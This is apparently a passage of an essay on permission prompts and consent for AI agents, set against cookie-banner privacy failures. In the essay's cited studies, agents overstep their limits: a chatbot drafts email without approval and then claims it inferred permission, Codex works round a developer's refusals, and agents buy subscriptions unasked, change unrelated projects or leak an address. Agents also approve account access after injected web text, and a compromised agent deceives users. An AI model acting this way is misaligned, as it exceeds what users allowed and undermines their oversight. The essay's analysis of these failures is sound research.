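Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) less often approved sensitive actions, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, without close review. These developers may simply be more careful, but the finding fits the idea that reviewers do better when they have something concrete to check.

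### Asking afterwards, or in advance

Another way to save the user's attention is to let the agent work and ask the user to approve the results afterward. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, the software that stores and retrieves files, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. At the end, the user sees one list of the files the agent added, changed or deleted, and can reject it. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command and reverse its own mistakes. In 11 test tasks with hidden damage, the agent reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

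The designers ran these tests on their own system. The system can't undo a leaked password, so it still prompts the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, and the prompt names the file instead of showing a command. A single review at the end is also a problem, because more than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found large changes hard to review.

Users can also decide in advance, as they can with browser privacy signals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people without a software background, who supervised a simulated agent that handled everyday tasks such as email and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group answered a prompt for every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: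 spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who set them blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the agent tried to act, and then they usually approved. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133. The groups differed in several ways, so the study can't show why the people with rules approved more.

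A person can use a browser signal to refuse all tracking and still read the news, but if she forbids all file changes, a coding agent can't fix her login page. The "never" rule suits a few requests, such as those for sensitive data or administrator rights, which many of Salerno and colleagues' respondents would refuse anyway.

### Whether the answer holds

Permission means little if the user cannot refuse or withdraw it. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI, only one of which, Codex, is a coding agent. In ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to set permissions for the browser it controlled, and it used Gmail without asking. Claude's chatbot once created an email draft without approval while set to "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way to revoke access to a folder except by uninstalling the app.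 Companies change these products often, so some of this may no longer be true. But a folder permission that users can withdraw only by uninstalling the app would fail the GDPR's test for withdrawing consent.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task by a different approach. He could not tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. A developer who refuses a request often wants the agent to find another way to finish the task, but sometimes wants it to drop the idea. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents let people say which they mean.

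Others had the opposite experience. The agent kept within its permissions but did more than they wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. The permission was broader than the task, and the agent had no rule limiting it to that project.

A developer can more easily find out what happened after her answer than a website visitor can, because the agent ran on her own machine and can leave a record there. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting logs of what agents do. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues log or audit their agents' actions.

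## What the failures predict for consent rules on more capable AI

A consent-based constraint lets an AI take certain actions affecting a person only with that person's permission. The permission prompts of coding agents are a narrow case because they mostly protect the developer who set the task. Other proposals would cover much more of a person's life, or extend to people who never asked an AI for anything.

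*«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) generalizes the idea. Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses "boundary" for anything that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a family's fence or a national border. In one example, Alex wants to hug his boss in a culture where people don't touch others without consent, and Critch treats asking permission as the protocol for crossing the boundary. He also writes that whether AI causes human extinction depends very much on whether such boundaries hold, including those of the body and mind. The essay doesn't set out a rule for AI, but the two claims together suggest that an AI should not cross a person's boundaries without asking.

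The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* includes a related proposal from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, who wants AI systems to verifiably meet safety criteria that include not violating people's natural boundaries. He thinks this could work even if the AI never valued people for their own sake.

*ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes consent rules for AI that would stay with a person for years and might store intimate details of her health, relationships and finances. Her consent would specify what the AI may sense, remember, infer, share, recommend and execute. She could revoke that consent at any time, and the AI would need her confirmation for any high-impact action.

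Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) write in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* that the failings of notice and choice are "even more acute" with AI agents, which can pass sensitive data to companies the user has never heard of. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) also argues that the assumptions behind current consent mechanisms fit agents poorly. Both papers base their arguments on how agents work, and neither measures how well consent works with them.

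### Six failures and what capability does to them

Nobody has tested a consent rule on an AI far more capable than today's, so the predictions in the table are inferences, some better supported than others.

| Failure in the privacy cases | Likely effect of greater capability | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding costs too much | Easier to read a request, harder to judge its consequences | Experiments with approval prompts |
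| Requests come too often | Worse | Arithmetic, and the length of today's coding sessions |
| The party that wants a yes designs the request | Worse where somebody profits from a yes | Cookie banner experiments |
| Harms add up | Worse | Demonstrations with invented users |
| Refusing costs too much | Little direct effect, but worse as people come to depend on AI | Meta's subscription offer and bargaining theory |
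| Companies ignore the answer | Could go either way | Product tests and untried designs |

### Reading a request and judging it

More capable AI would help with reading the terms. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, describes a system he built at a consumer technology company to record which version of the terms each user had accepted. He reports that the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. An AI agent could read all the terms and check the relevant clause before each action, so the 244 hours a year that McDonald and Cranor estimated for reading privacy policies would shrink to almost nothing.

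But a short request can be hard to judge. Suppose an AI that manages a woman's savings asks to move a third of them into a new fund. She can read the request in five seconds, but to know whether the move is wise, she would need the financial skill that she lacked when she handed the job to the AI. She can check less of what it proposes as its skill grows further beyond hers.

She could ask the AI to explain, but then she relies on the party that wants her permission. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them. Honest explanations help only partly. In Hossain and colleagues' own experiment, participants approved 24% of unsafe requests even when the prompt stated the relevant facts and their combined effect. The office tasks in that experiment are probably easier to judge than the plans of a much more capable AI.

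### A thousand requests a day

Suppose an AI takes 1,000 actions a day that affect its user, and asks her about each one. If she spends 30 seconds on every request, the total is

1,000 × 30 seconds = 30,000 seconds, or about 8.3 hours

The 1,000 is an assumption, though a single session with a coding agent can already include hundreds of rounds. The 30 seconds is close to the 33 seconds participants took with the best of Hossain's prompts. At that pace, answering the AI would be a full-time job, and she would still approve some harmful actions.

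If she spends 15 minutes a day answering requests, she can answer 30, or 3% of the total. If the AI did ten times as much, she could answer only 0.3%. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* explains why the number of requests is likely to grow: one instruction can trigger many smaller actions involving other services and agents, including retries and fallbacks, while nobody is present.

A more capable AI could choose the 3% well and show her only the requests she would want to see. The AI would then decide which of its own actions need her consent. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users control agents. In five of them, the user isn't asked to set any rules, and the system predicts what she would allow from the context, such as her request. Commercial products can do this too. When Michael and Roesner asked Claude's chatbot why it had created an email draft without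 approval, it claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt.

### Who words the question

Websites can influence people's answers to consent requests without AI. In an experiment by Farronato and colleagues, moving "Reject all" to a second page cut refusals by two-thirds. A capable AI could go further by wording each request for the person reading it, picking a moment when she is busy, and learning from her earlier refusals. This is an inference, because the experiment tested fixed layouts, but each step uses abilities that also make an AI a good assistant.

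Whether an AI would do this depends on who benefits when the user consents. Kochar and colleagues report that AI companies have begun selling advertising. Advertisers can install a script on their websites that sends page views and purchases to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI says that advertisers receive neither raw conversations nor the chatbot's memories of a user. Still, a company with advertising income has a reason to want broad permissions, unlike a company funded by subscriptions.

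A second motive could come from training. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, a refusal can keep it from getting the reward. Codex's change of approach after one developer's refusals fits this explanation, but it fits a search for an acceptable alternative equally well.

Companies can also avoid asking for consent by setting a default. Kochar and colleagues built a demonstration in which an agent booked a weekend trip for a user. The agent had six actions to take, including buying a non-refundable ticket, sending passport details to an airline and signing the user up for a newsletter. When the platform's default settings counted as consent, the agent took four of the six actions without the user's approval. The researchers designed the example, so it illustrates a risk but doesn't measure how common it is. They also audited 30 real products from 18 companies and found that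 only 40% of the documented settings stated what the default was.

### Small permissions that add up

In another of their demonstrations, a user ran eight ordinary web searches chosen by the researchers, on subjects such as the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, and the signs of anxiety. None of the searches directly contained personal data, but an AI classifier combined them into a profile of her health, money, housing, mental health and job status. Such inferences could be wrong about a real person, who may have been looking something up for her mother. A more capable AI would probably need fewer clues and make fewer mistakes.

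Permissions to act combine in the same way. An agent that may read a calendar and send email can tell a stranger when the house will be empty, even though its user approved each permission for a sensible reason. No user will review all 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three that 20 permissions can form.

The best argument that greater capability would help here is that software could quickly compare a new fact with the 50,000 that Solove's imaginary user had already disclosed, which she could not do herself. But the software would need to hold all 50,000, and even then it could not check them against records that only a data broker has or account for a method of analysis that nobody has invented yet.

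Consent also has to come from the right people. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* asks whose consent counts when an agent affects people who never dealt with it. Kogan's quiz app had the same problem, since its installers could not agree on behalf of their friends. Asking the bystanders brings back the problem of frequency. If the agents of 1,000 other people each asked the woman with the savings one question a day, she would again need 8.3 hours a day to answer them.

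### A place to walk away to

The football parent who had to accept Facebook's tracking, pay or lose her group had little bargaining power. Critch's essay offers a way to make that precise with bargaining theory, which predicts the deal two parties will reach partly from their disagreement point, meaning what each would have without a deal. In John Nash's solution, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over that point.

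Suppose a person and a company that runs an AI can share 10 units of benefit, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. If her share is *x*, Nash's solution maximises *x* × (10 − *x*), which gives her 5. Now suppose the company can make walking away cost her 4 units, for instance because her friends and records are on its service. The solution then maximises

(*x* + 4) × (10 − *x*)

and her share falls to 3. She still agrees, and she is right to, because refusing would leave her at −4. Her consent is informed and rational, yet the company has obtained a better deal by making refusal worse.

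Critch points out that the usual theory treats the disagreement point as fixed, a limitation Nash wrote about in 1953. Treating it as fixed makes sense only if something protects it, as social norms protect people's homes. A rule that requires the AI to ask for consent does not provide that protection.

Greater capability will probably make refusal harder, though only indirectly, because people will give a more useful AI more of their lives to run. Someone whose AI handles her bills, medical appointments and messages would struggle to go a week without it, and could hardly refuse new terms at short notice. The effect would be stronger if employers and public offices assumed that everyone had such an AI. Greater capability might also make it easier for her to leave, for example if a competitor's AI could move her records and contacts in an afternoon. Whether companies would have to allow that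 is a question for competition law.

### Answers passed down a chain

A browser sends its privacy signal straight to each website, but an agent may pass a user's data through several other systems. In an example from Kochar and colleagues, a user asks her agent to book a trip, and it passes her name and dates to a travel company's agent, which passes them to a hotel's agent and a booking system. She typically knows only the first of these. The protocols that agents use to connect to tools and to each other have no field for a privacy preference, so the researchers put one in a general-purpose field. In a test that queried eight technology publishers, those that honoured the preference stopped logging the agent's calls, but the log kept by the company providing the AI model was almost unchanged.

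Kadaboina's *Anumati* describes how agents could leave better evidence than people do. It distinguishes proof of acceptance, a dated record that somebody agreed, from proof of adherence, a record for each action that cites the clause the agent considered, its reasoning and its decision. A regulator could read such records, whereas a cookie banner leaves only a click. The weakness is that the agent writes its own records. Kadaboina checked the design with formal verification software and tested his sample code, but did not observe agents using it under pressure.

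He also cites a 2025 survey of 30 agents. Six had statements that their web crawlers respect robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, and sixteen had no clear statement. The lack of a clear statement doesn't prove that an agent ignores the file, but it makes compliance harder to check.

AI can also make enforcement easier. Li and colleagues showed this with a tool that checked consent forms, though it could check only what the forms displayed.

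A consent rule also assumes that the AI will obey a refusal. When a website ignores "Reject all", a regulator can fine its owner. But a fine on the developer may come too late if a very capable AI has already done something irreversible. The rule can't stop the AI by itself, so something else must, such as software that blocks the action until the user permits it. Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 proposals had proved its enforcement correct, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

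### An AI that answers for the user

Perhaps people's own AI could answer these requests when they can't answer them all themselves. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent that would start from a profile of the user's attitudes to privacy. It might accept analytics cookies on news sites for someone unconcerned about privacy, and it would refuse all tracking by outside companies for someone strict. It would read each site's policy, settle routine cases itself, and pass unclear or risky ones to the user, explaining what was uncertain. If even the minimum data collection looked dangerous, it would suggest another service. The user could review its reasons and overrule it.

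The design addresses several failures. The agent doesn't get tired, a grey button doesn't hurry it, and the user sees few enough requests to think about them. Freiberger's short position paper doesn't test the design, and he lists its risks himself. The agent could misread a policy, a vendor could make the agent serve the vendor's own interests, and the profile would be a new store of sensitive data, which he wants to keep on the user's device.

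He also doubts how far European law allows such delegation, since consent must be freely given and specific, so he calls the agent a "decision-support tool rather than a legal proxy". That description fits the cases the agent passes to the user better than the ones it decides alone. If the agent accepts cookies on a site the user has never heard of, she has not made a specific choice about that site.

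An early experiment gives some idea of what agents do without such instructions. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, copied an Austrian newspaper's website and asked agents built on three AI models to summarise the main article. The site showed one of three cookie banners, each with an "Accept all" button and the option to refuse on a further page. The table shows how often the agents accepted in ten trials.

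| Cookie banner | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footer that the agent could ignore | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Box that blocked the page | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Box with openly manipulative wording | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models turned down the manipulative box, which made the crude claim that 97.3% of users chose full activation. But on the two ordinary banners, which hid the option to refuse, the agents accepted in 48 of 60 trials and never opened the detailed settings. Hiding the option to refuse also works on people.

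The sample is small, so ten acceptances out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. Repeated trials of one model on one page are also weak evidence about other pages. Newer models have replaced all three models tested. The agents received no instructions about cookies, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can represent a user whose preferences it knows.

In the same experiment, the researchers asked the agents to find a sweepstake and sign up, and gave them invented card details to use if needed. Entering required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude bought one in all ten trials and Gemini in seven. The agents appear to have treated the task as permission to pay. OpenAI's Operator, another agent in the study, pauses for the user to confirm logins, purchases and subscriptions, which is safer but puts the decision back on the user.

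Newer tests examine related problems. *BrowserArena* (2025) measured whether agents could close a privacy pop-up on the BBC's website, without considering what they agreed to. If developers train agents to do well on measures like that, the agents will learn to dismiss banners. Even the research agent of Li and colleagues dismisses them by looking for a button labelled "Reject All", "Deny All" or "Accept All". In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), agents running on more recent models approved access to a user's account that their task had never mentioned, after text on a web page prompted them to.

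Better models may fix these mistakes, but an agent could still serve someone other than its user. An advertising company that supplied an agent would have the same conflict of interest as a website that designs its own cookie banner, and the user would see fewer of the decisions. Kadaboina also notes that under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law, a contract formed by an electronic agent can bind the person using the agent even if she is unaware of the contract.

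Kochar and colleagues reject delegated consent. In their scheme, a user decides which kinds of task an agent may carry out alone. If she is absent and her instructions don't cover a decision, the agent must bring it to her or decline. It may never express a preference on her behalf. This is safer than Freiberger's proposal, but she has to answer more requests. A compromise would let the agent refuse on her behalf but not accept, since a mistaken refusal is usually easier to undo, as it is with cookie banners.

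### Where the comparison with privacy is weakest

The privacy cases may be a poor guide to AI because the harm from an AI agent's action is easier to picture than the harm from a cookie, and the agent's maker may gain nothing when the user agrees. For the same reasons, a coding agent's prompt should be easier to answer well than a cookie banner. Harm can be easy to picture outside coding too. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 report in *The Guardian* that Meta's AI agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, sending a buyer to his house. Requests for permission to take such actions could therefore produce better consent than cookie banners do, provided that the requests are rare.

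A company that gains nothing when users consent has good reason to write clear prompts, so consent will probably work better for paid tools than it has on websites. Careless approval is still a problem, though. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command.

A veto can also matter even if people seldom use it. Suppose a company gains *G* when a user approves a harmful request and loses *L* when she refuses and complains. If she refuses with probability *d*, the request pays only when

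(1 − *d*) × *G* > *d* × *L*

At a refusal rate of 13.6%, the company is better off not asking if a refusal would cost it more than about 6.4 times what an approval would bring. A refused destructive command could easily cost that much if a newspaper reported it. A refused cookie costs the website almost nothing beyond the lost tracking, so even a high refusal rate won't stop it from asking. Vetoes therefore deter harmful requests where refusals have consequences for the company that asks, which they rarely had on the web.

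Refusals also produce information. If 50 people each had a 13.6% chance of refusing the same dangerous request, the chance that all of them would approve it is less than one in 1,000. A developer who investigated every unusual refusal could find a fault that most users had missed. This depends on people deciding independently and on somebody collecting their reports.

The veto is weaker as protection for a single person. Even with Hossain's best prompt, people approved 24% of unsafe requests. At that rate, someone who faced five unsafe requests would have a 75% chance of approving at least one. That may be tolerable if she can restore a deleted file from a backup, but not if one approval empties her savings account. A very capable AI seeking a particular answer could also choose whom to ask and when, which would make both calculations unreliable.

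### Fewer requests, fixed limits or a delegate

People who accept that consent fails when it is requested too often disagree about what to do instead. Some would have AI agents ask less often. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests designing agents to ask as rarely as possible, and treating consent to highly sensitive decisions as a security check in which users must prove who they are. At 30 seconds each, ten serious requests a day would take five minutes. Kochar and colleagues also warn against repeating the flood of cookie banners.

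When an AI agent asks for consent less often, each request has to cover more. An agent that asks "May I manage your finances this year?" needs to ask only once, but the person who says yes can't know which decisions she has approved. Agents also change after she agrees. In another demonstration by Kochar and colleagues, a productivity assistant gained two new tools six months after the user signed up, one for sending email and one for tracking behaviour. Without a check, her old consent covered both. They fixed this by keeping a record of the kinds of tool she had agreed to and leaving anything new switched off until she approved it. This makes a broad request safer, but it means asking her again later.

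Others would prohibit some actions even with consent. According to a comment in *boundaries and ai safety compilation*, there is no conflict when a surgeon cuts into a patient who has agreed, but consent does not always cancel a violation. Dalrymple's criterion also limits the AI's conduct rather than leaving the question to the user, although someone would have to decide whether an invited crossing counts as a violation.

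Kochar and colleagues propose a limit of this kind for data. An agent could use personal data only as far as the user's task requires, whatever the company's terms allow, unless there was proof that the user understood what she was agreeing to. That is a demanding test, since fewer than half the parents in the best design tried by Ma and colleagues passed a short quiz on a privacy policy at the first attempt. Users may lose little from this limit. When Kochar and colleagues blocked unneeded uses of data in their travel-planning and email demonstrations, the user received the same itinerary and the same edited email.

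A limit has to define the forbidden action, which is harder for a general-purpose AI than for an advertising company. "Only what the task requires" is clear when the task is to change one word in a file, but much less clear when someone tells an AI to look after her elderly father, whose calls, medicines and bank account could all be relevant.

Delegated consent is the most attractive of the three options if AI becomes much more capable, because it is the only one that scales with the number of requests. The whole difficulty then becomes choosing the delegate. A person with a loyal and competent agent may need no other protection for most decisions, but to choose well she has to judge something that knows more than she does and that another company may have built. Given the evidence on how people accept terms, she will probably make that one choice in a few seconds.
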